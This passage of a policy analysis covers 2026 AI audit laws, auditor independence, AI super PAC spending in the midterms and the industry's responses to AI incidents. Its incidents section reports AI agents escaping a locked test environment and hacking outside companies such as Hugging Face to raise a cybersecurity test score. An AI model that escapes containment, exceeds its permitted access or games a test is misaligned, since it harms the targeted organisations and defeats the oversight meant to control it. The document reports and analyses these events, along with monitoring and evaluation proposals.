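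AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. It requires California to open a public register by 2029, after which only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with state AI law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not examine their own work, have an interest that would impair their judgement, or assign anyone to an audit who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final act only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to treat it leniently.

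| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who may carry it out | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Any qualified auditor, which may apply for designation as a verifier | From 2029, only registered auditors |
| Standard | The act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | Methods that the verifier proposes | Widely recognised industry standards, where suitable ones exist |
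| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Whatever the developer agrees to | Whatever the developer agrees to, but the report must disclose important gaps |
| Legal effect | Fines for a developer that breaks the act | An audit can serve as evidence in a lawsuit | An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration |

None of these laws will show whether regulatory markets work. Illinois requires an audit but has no state-approved verifiers, and California will approve verifiers but will not require anyone to hire them. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are closer to the original design.

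### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

A developer that can choose its verifier may choose the one most likely to approve its models. Credit ratings had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis because the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the official US inquiry into the crisis. More competition may have made ratings worse. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that when Fitch grew into a serious rival to the two dominant agencies, those agencies' ratings of corporate bonds became more generous and predicted defaults less well.

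Illinois and California both forbid developers from making an auditor's fee depend on its findings. This stops developers from directly paying for a favourable audit, but a developer that dislikes the findings can still hire a different auditor the next year.

The threat of losing a licence should discourage leniency, but it works poorly in a small market. Suppose a verifier has four clients who pay equal fees, and one of them will leave if it receives a bad report. An honest verifier keeps three clients. A lenient one keeps all four, unless officials catch it and take away its licence, in which case it loses everything. If *p* is the probability that officials catch it, honesty pays better only when:

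3 > 4 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/4

If auditors lose their licence when caught being lenient, an auditor with *n* clients has a financial reason to be honest when the probability of being caught exceeds 1/*n*. An accounting firm with 200 clients would have this incentive even if officials caught only one lenient audit in 100. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so officials would need to catch a much larger share or impose fines as well. They might also hesitate to suspend a verifier if only two or three were able to do the work.

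Financial auditing shows that having many clients is not enough to keep an auditor independent. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, had thousands of other clients, and it collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came to light. But the partners who handled the Enron account depended heavily on that one client, which paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Congress responded by barring auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and by creating a public board to inspect auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors look for risky audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, after two decades of close supervision, private auditors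 need to be checked.

An AI verifier may depend on a developer for access to its models as well as for fees. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which the company provided free, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The model came from the same family as those involved in the attack. This does not show that METR went easy on OpenAI, but few non-profits could have paid for that access themselves, and a less cooperative company might have refused to help.

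### Immature tests and scarce auditors

Aircraft certification is a more encouraging example of delegation. The US aviation regulator has long let manufacturers' employees certify much of the companies' work on its behalf, and flying has become extremely safe. Dario Amodei wants to regulate frontier AI in a similar way. In a June 2026 essay that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

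The Boeing 737 MAX shows how delegation can fail. The regulator let Boeing's employees do much of the certification, and the company misled it about a flight-control system that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Independent auditors would avoid Boeing's conflict of interest, but they would still rely on information from the developer, and officials would need enough expertise to notice when something was missing.

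Engineers know far more about why aircraft crash than anyone knows about how a frontier model might cause a catastrophe. After a crash, investigators can find out whether the aircraft deserved its certificate. A lenient audit of a frontier model might go unnoticed for years because the disaster it should have prevented was unlikely in any one year. Both problems make it harder for officials to catch a bad auditor, however strict the penalties.

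The Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups, which have an obvious interest in delay, told California legislators that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, without common procedures, rules of conduct or enough people to do the work. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none yet exist for the safety of frontier models. Latham & Watkins also expects few firms to qualify at first, because accountants often lack knowledge of AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the developers.

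This is a good argument for starting with narrow audits, and a weaker one for having none. An auditor can check today whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately. Deciding whether those tests prove a model safe is much harder. Firms are unlikely to train auditors until they expect customers, and Illinois gave them about 18 months' notice by requiring audits only from 2028. Once auditors make a living from the requirement, though, they will have an interest in keeping it, which is the kind of path dependency Ball warns about.

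### Safeguards

Most proposed safeguards are meant to make verifiers less dependent on the developer. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee also quotes, would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and to unredacted risk reports. Evaluators would publish a review saying whether they agreed with the developer's assessment, and could generally publish any other concerns that did not reveal confidential information. Ball's bank-style supervision would keep much more of this private. Anthropic, which would itself be under review, also suggested that governments fund evaluators or pool fees from developers, so that no evaluator depended on one company for its income.

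An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that such changes can work. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a random selection of plants. At these plants, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less. Repeated checks would probably be less effective in AI, because the risk from a model is much harder to measure than smoke, but verifiers would face the same conflict of interest as the auditors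 did under the old rules.

None of the three state laws assigns auditors to companies or pools their fees. Random assignment would also remove the choice of verifier, which appeals to people who fear a central regulator. A developer stuck with an overcautious verifier would be little better off than one waiting for a government office. Legislators could compromise by letting each developer choose its main verifier while the state assigned a second, paid from pooled fees, to repeat part of the work. The developer could still leave a bad verifier, and a lenient verifier would risk having the second one find what it had missed.

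## What did the money and votes of the 2026 US elections show?

Congress will decide whether federal law requires outside audits and whether states may require more, so both sides of the AI dispute tried to influence who was elected to it in 2026. They worked mainly through two networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. People who had made money from AI helped fund both networks.

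### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants a single, light federal framework for AI that overrides state laws. Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave another $25 million. The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission, because it wanted allies in Congress whichever party won.

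Public First appeared a few months later to oppose it. Its founders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads ARI, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They want stricter oversight of AI companies and object to overriding state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Public First also has an arm for each party. Its parent, Public First Action, is a non-profit that does not have to name its donors. It claimed to have raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

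Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said it had barred the group from using either gift to influence any candidate's election. The gifts can still indirectly increase the group's election spending, because using them to pay for policy work leaves more of its other donations for elections. Amodei also gave $1 million himself.

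Molly White, a researcher who tracks the technology industry's political spending, said in an interview carried by WYSU (2026) that the rivalry "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". That is a little too simple, because Brockman donates in a personal capacity, OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections, and both companies supported Illinois's audit law. Still, a voter who distrusts AI companies could reasonably distrust both networks.

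The sums the networks announce are hard to check. In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. By July, its three super PACs had reported raising $75.8 million, according to Citation Needed's tracker, which uses Federal Election Commission filings. Pledges and money held by the network's non-profit may explain the difference. Brockman cancelled one pledge, for a further $25 million, after OpenAI's employees objected.

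### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC network funded by the cryptocurrency industry and by Andreessen and Horowitz. The strategist Josh Vlasto works for both groups. In 2024 Fairshake gave moderate sums to friendly candidates in both parties and spent heavily against a few critics to frighten the rest. Its advertisements focused on whatever issues would move voters, seldom cryptocurrency. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost her Senate race in California, and $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who also lost.

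The threat works best when few voters care about the subject, because a legislator who gives in then loses no support among constituents. It also works better when the critics have no money. Cryptocurrency met both conditions fairly well in 2024, but AI met neither in 2026.

Even Fairshake's reputation may be due in large part to luck. Brown lost in a Republican year, then won Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026, a Democratic year, even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to stop him. The national mood explains both results more simply than the advertising does.

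### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the state assemblyman behind New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running for Congress in the 12th district, in Manhattan, which is so safely Democratic that the June primary would decide the race. He promised independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible kill switch, and later proposed taxing AI to compensate workers who lost their jobs to it.

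The advertisements against Bores mostly attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a software company that serves the US immigration authorities, rather than focusing on AI. Bores replied that he had left because of the company's immigration work, and pointed out that one of Palantir's founders was a donor to Leading the Future.

The largest sums from outside the campaigns came from these sources, according to Stan and to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*:

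| Source | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8.1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First's Democratic arm) | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC (backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism) | For Bores | $2.5 million |
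| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

Stan's figure for Public First is higher, at about $15 million. With most of the votes counted, Lasher had 39 per cent and Bores 35.

Bloomberg's money made spending on the two sides nearly equal, so the result does not show that $8 million beat $19 million. Lasher also had endorsements from the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and from Governor Hochul, both of whom he had worked for. On Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent the day before the vote. Lasher's rose from 61 per cent to 68, so both men gained at the expense of the other candidates.

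Measuring the effect of the attack would require knowing how Bores would have done without it. The advertisements presumably lost him some votes. They also brought him national press coverage and led safety advocates to give far more than they had planned. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, argued that the backlash lifted Bores from single figures in the polls to within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin was an ally of Bores, and the polls he relied on were erratic. In March each network commissioned its own poll of the district. Public First's had Bores in the lead with 20 per cent, while Leading the Future's gave him 11 and put Lasher, the eventual winner, on 6, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

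Leading the Future cared less about the seat than about warning other candidates, and the warning achieved little for the money. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. According to Fortune (2026), he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as the man he beat. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would take his cues from neither. Candidates elsewhere may have chosen to keep quiet about AI, which nobody could observe, but many Democrats campaigned openly against the industry that autumn.

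### The results in November

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, of whom ten won (59 per cent). Leading the Future backed 48, of whom 41 won (85 per cent), with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published the figures. These win rates do not measure either group's influence.

Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 97 per cent chance of winning without its help, and the other eight had an even chance. About 43 of them would then have won if the network had never existed:

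(40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.50) = 42.8

Fairshake claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026. A record like this can make a donor look more influential than it is, because most of the candidates were expected to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Public First's lower score has the opposite problem, because the group entered some hard contests. It also backed Republicans in a year when Democrats won at least 259 House seats and took the Senate.

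Money is most likely to change the result of a primary, because fewer people vote and all the candidates belong to the same party. Public First spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, and she narrowly won her primary. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Its analysis of federal records found that, by late October, just 5 per cent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

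The industry spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in a contested race in November. Estimates of the spending by groups linked to Leading the Future range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Safety advocates did better in Colorado's 8th district, where Manny Rutinel, an author of the state's AI law, unseated a Republican whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, also won a House seat with Public First's support. Carson called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But Democrats also won seats where neither network had spent money, so Rutinel might well have won without Public First's help.

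Total spending is uncertain too. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. White's tracker counts only $79 million from all AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' own totals may include advocacy that the law does not treat as campaign spending. None of these figures is final, because super PACs had until 3 December to file post-election reports with the Federal Election Commission.

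Winning candidates do not always do what their donors hoped. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, but he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and says AI could "destroy our kids".

The network had just over $20 million left and can still hope to block legislation, which takes fewer allies than passing it. But some on its own side have lost faith in the strategy. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the network had named, said he would not give again.

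### What the polls asked

The exit poll is the best evidence of what voters thought on the day, although news reports mostly paraphrase its questions. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NBC's figures. On a separate question, 23 per cent called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Lau and colleagues describe the NBC result as being about both AI and data centres, which makes it sound more like a verdict on AI policy than it was.

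Voters could call more than one issue crucial or major. Fifty-six per cent said this of data centres, and nearly nine in ten said the same of the cost of living, according to Cyprus Mail's *US midterms* (2026). The two concerns overlap, because many people blame data centres for their electricity bills.

Other polls suggest that most people who object to data centres are not thinking about dangerous models. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed a data centre in their community. When researchers asked for reasons in people's own words, harm to the environment came up in 28 per cent of answers, quality of life in 15 and utility costs in 10. Only 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Opponents were more likely to favour Democrats even after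 the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics, but a survey taken at one moment cannot show which opinion came first.

An October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, summarised in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked about particular dangers. The shares of Americans who saw a "high risk" were:

- 73 per cent for AI hacking secure computer systems
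- 65 per cent for the loss of many jobs
- 62 per cent for people losing the ability to make decisions without AI
- 54 per cent for greater economic inequality
- 33 per cent for human extinction.

A third of the country is a large share for a fear that most people would have thought eccentric in 2022. Still, it was the smallest of these five figures, even though this was the danger that first brought safety advocates together. Half of those polled also said that AI was good for them personally, so public opinion of AI is less negative than the exit poll suggests.

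Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University that they would be more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter "guardrails" for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Safety advocates often cite results of this kind. But "guardrails" is a vague term, and even Leading the Future promised "strong and smart guardrails" after Bores lost. The poll result shows that voters want some kind of action, but not whether they prefer annual audits to quarterly reports.

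Ballot measures were more specific. Voters approved 40 of the 41 that Talking Points Memo counts as restricting data centres, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and an outright ban in Ohio. These are substantive limits, much blunter than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. They also target different harms, such as data centre noise, which safety frameworks do not address. The Ohio ban does not require anyone to test a model for its ability to make weapons.

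### Populists on the left and the right

Populists in both parties took up AI during the campaign, as Anton Leicht had predicted. Those on the left mainly attacked the wealth and power of the AI companies' owners. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said Democrats had to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires". Jon Ossoff, the Georgia senator, combined this complaint with the safety advocates' own, accusing "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning of human extinction.

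Ossoff's line shows that the two causes can fit together, but their supporters are not natural allies. Foushee beat Nida Allam, a progressive, with Public First's help. A reader commenting on Transformer's article about Bores's defeat called him a "subversive element" because of his ties to Anthropic, and objected to his belief in a well-regulated AI future. Someone who wants less AI can object to a company that builds frontier models even if it asks for audits.

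Opposition on the right is less united, because Trump supports data centres and has called warnings about AI a "hoax". Republicans are almost evenly divided on whether AI is good for society, yet 55 per cent told Quinnipiac they would oppose a data centre in their own community. Brendan Steinhauser, who once ran a Republican senator's campaign and now leads the Alliance for Secure AI, takes a view close to Casar's, saying that data centres stand for people's fear of losing their jobs and for corruption by "Big Tech oligarchs".

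Several Republican politicians noticed the change late. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this a pause "in name only" and won the election.

A populist majority on AI might not help either of the older camps. Accelerationists would face voters who want to stop the construction that faster AI development depends on. Safety advocates would have more allies against the industry, but those allies would have other priorities. A member of Congress can try to please these voters by restricting data centres, protecting children from chatbots and taxing the companies, without changing the duties of frontier developers.

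## Did the AI incidents and training pauses of 2026 change either side's position?

Before the summer of 2026, critics could dismiss most of what safety advocates feared as speculation. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, and some of the organisations targeted that summer never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) lists government websites in Australia and the United States among the targets and cites a report that the companies are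 investigating tens of thousands of incidents. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic paused some of its own.

The attack made some people take safety advocates' warnings more seriously after years of talk about extinction had not. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said that many journalists had thought the warnings too speculative until OpenAI lost control of its own agents in the real world. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, wasn't surprised that a model told to hack had hacked, and he called the step from there to human extinction "a very, very big jump". He is right that the attack is weak evidence about the odds of extinction. But nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI found out from the victim.

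### What the AI companies asked for

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted federal rules before the attack. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A week later Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that Trump's order should go further and make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying proposal, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, included a risk report at least every six months and a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies could not choose lenient ones. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, but he did not yet propose slowing the whole industry.

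The first public request for a way to slow AI development came from the companies' own employees. On 28 July, 1,134 of them, including chief executives and chief scientists, published "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they called for neither a stop nor a pause, whereas the signatories of the 2023 letter had wanted an immediate pause. The statement appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and organising a thousand signatures probably takes longer than that, so the attack may have affected how people received the statement more than what it said.

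OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company. It believed that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it, according to the text in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that on 8 September (some reports say the 9th) OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and dropped its opposition to four California bills. The call for national rules was a smaller change than it looked, given the June blueprint. Dropping its opposition to the state bills was a clearer change, since in 2024 it had argued that the federal government should handle such risks.

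### Amodei's three steps

Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

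He gave two reasons for the change. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. He believed this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He offered no calculation for this forecast, and it should carry less weight than his argument about research time.

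Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
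- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The evaluators resemble bank supervisors, the model for Dean Ball's private regulators and a precedent Amodei also cites. Only the second step is new, since a limit on the rate of progress is a substantive limit. But Amodei said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and he gave no figure for how fast was too fast. Lambert objected in ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make any such limit hard to write into law.

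Sam Altman changed his position the most among the rival chief executives. Axios calls him a leading proponent of acceleration, but he said that he had felt the July breach "viscerally" and that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare. After Amodei's essay, he promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models from the public would not have prevented the July attack, which happened before any release. Musk's support was not a change of position, since he had also endorsed SB 1047 two years earlier.

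Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei, as Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Hassabis had signed the extinction statement in 2023, and David Sacks was already naming him in August as a supporter of a federal testing body. Meta was more guarded. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that alignment (making models reliably do what people intend) could be "the gating factor for scaling" as Meta approached the frontier, as quoted in the Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. That would leave Meta to decide when to slow down. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later welcomed voluntary audits.

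None of this satisfied people who distrust the companies. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower pace would suit a company that was already ahead. That is a reason not to let the leading companies set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit would be a mistake.

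### How accelerationists responded

Trump refused to slow down. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, according to Alberto. On 14 September he dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and claimed the industry already had enough regulation. Amodei's third step also met opposition in Beijing, where the state newspaper Global Times called his essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. The White House did later agree to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

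Trump's officials had nevertheless restricted frontier models weeks before the July attack. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed an export control that barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic said that complying meant disabling both models for every customer, as Page (2026) reports in *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI*. In early August officials met the big laboratories to clear up confusion about how Washington regulated frontier models. But Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, found that the rulebook remained secret and that smaller laboratories were unhappy. The administration objects more to general rules for frontier AI than to government power over it.

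Sacks had left his White House job in May but still co-chaired Trump's council of science and technology advisers. On 13 September he surprised both sides by telling Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. In the post, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he argued that their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He added that caution was in their own interest, because they could face enormous product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He rejected compulsory approval of models and doubted that METR, which Amodei had suggested as an evaluator, was independent of Anthropic.

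Sacks's argument is strong against anyone who says a company cannot slow down by itself. Anthropic could have done so without a law, at some disadvantage to itself. His solution for the two companies together is less convincing. He told them to "agree not to build" superintelligence and to stop pretending that they needed an antitrust exemption, but antitrust law generally restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they offer. He also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that if "we just pause all development", China would race ahead. If a pause would have that effect on the country, the leading companies can reasonably fear that their own rivals would race ahead if they paused.

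Sacks's view of the danger had changed little by September. In May 2025 he had called loss of control a legitimate worry that Anthropic exaggerated, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In September he told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" but that the risks could be managed. In remarks that circulated on 1 December, he went further, saying his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. He called this "a recipe for Frankenstein". Safety advocates have said much the same for years. But Sacks was criticising how Anthropic trains Claude, and he used the fear as a new argument against his old opponent rather than as a new reason to regulate.

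Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, the company that was attacked, argued that existing cybersecurity laws were probably sufficient rather than calling for new ones, as Bolt (2026) reports in *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need*. His company depends on open models and so has an interest in light regulation, but he also had more reason than most people to want OpenAI restrained. Leading the Future, which Andreessen helped to fund, continued its campaign through the autumn.

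Ball warned in June of an overcorrection towards regulation. That month he also joined OpenAI to lead a team called Strategic Futures, according to Page. He had been the most useful test of whether new evidence could change a sceptic's mind, because he had publicly changed his own over SB 53. He now works for the company whose agents attacked Hugging Face, so readers will find it harder to separate his judgement of the attack from his employer's interests.

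### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six companies: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

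The single page describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and ensure the company fixes any problems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or testing method. The clause on hacking responds directly to the summer's incidents.

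No part of the accord is enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies objects that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove a company has broken a promise worded that way. The official considers the accord less detailed than the voluntary commitments Biden obtained in 2023. That is fair, although the closing lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, are firmer and state that the companies "are committed to doing this".

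Many critics of the industry ridiculed the accord. The psychologist Gary Marcus summarised it as "Trust us" and pointed out that it did not mention pacing, which two signatories, Amodei and Musk, had endorsed about two weeks earlier. The legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall complained that it let companies define safety, according to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology. Amodei also welcomed it as a call for the whole industry to take steps like his own. The accord fits Sacks's view that safety is the companies' job, since it creates no office that could delay a release.

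The accord is weaker than the state laws in force or forthcoming. It does not require signatories to publish anything, whereas Illinois will require large developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit. The accord's promises could still become legally binding in California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. A company that copied the accord's four layers into its framework could break the law by ignoring them.

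### From procedure to prohibition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a far more restrictive measure that month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Crowell & Moring, it would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from AI. Unlike the accord and SB 53, the bill would restrict what developers can build, however carefully they test their models.

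The scope of the bill's ban depends on how it defines superintelligence. Its criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents showed in July that they could get into secured systems, and Amodei says that models across the industry are starting to speed up AI research. The ban could apply to models already in use if a court read each criterion as sufficient by itself, but it might apply to none for years if a model had to meet all of them. Accelerationists also have good grounds to treat the pause as an indefinite halt, because it would last until Congress and the president had created an agency, and they have yet to agree on even an incident report.

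Others besides the bill's sponsors also moved towards limits. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would bar models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the launch of Team Human, a campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

In November, Amodei took a position between the accord and the ban. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The first three are procedural and close to what Anthropic wanted in June. The last two limit development, and Amodei was now asking Congress to impose them on his own company. He also opposed any federal law that would stop states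 from going further on frontier safety. But he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi supports most of these proposals and asks whether Amodei would want a pause if every relevant country joined it, which Amodei doesn't say. If he would, he disagrees with the people who want a halt about China; otherwise, he disagrees with them about whether anyone can build superintelligence safely. Amodei believes Anthropic can, but Zvi finds no argument for this in Amodei's essay.

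Congress was also shifting, though more slowly. In November members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate AI malfunctions, and a group of business leaders called for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt dangerous models, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Did the attack vindicate early regulation?

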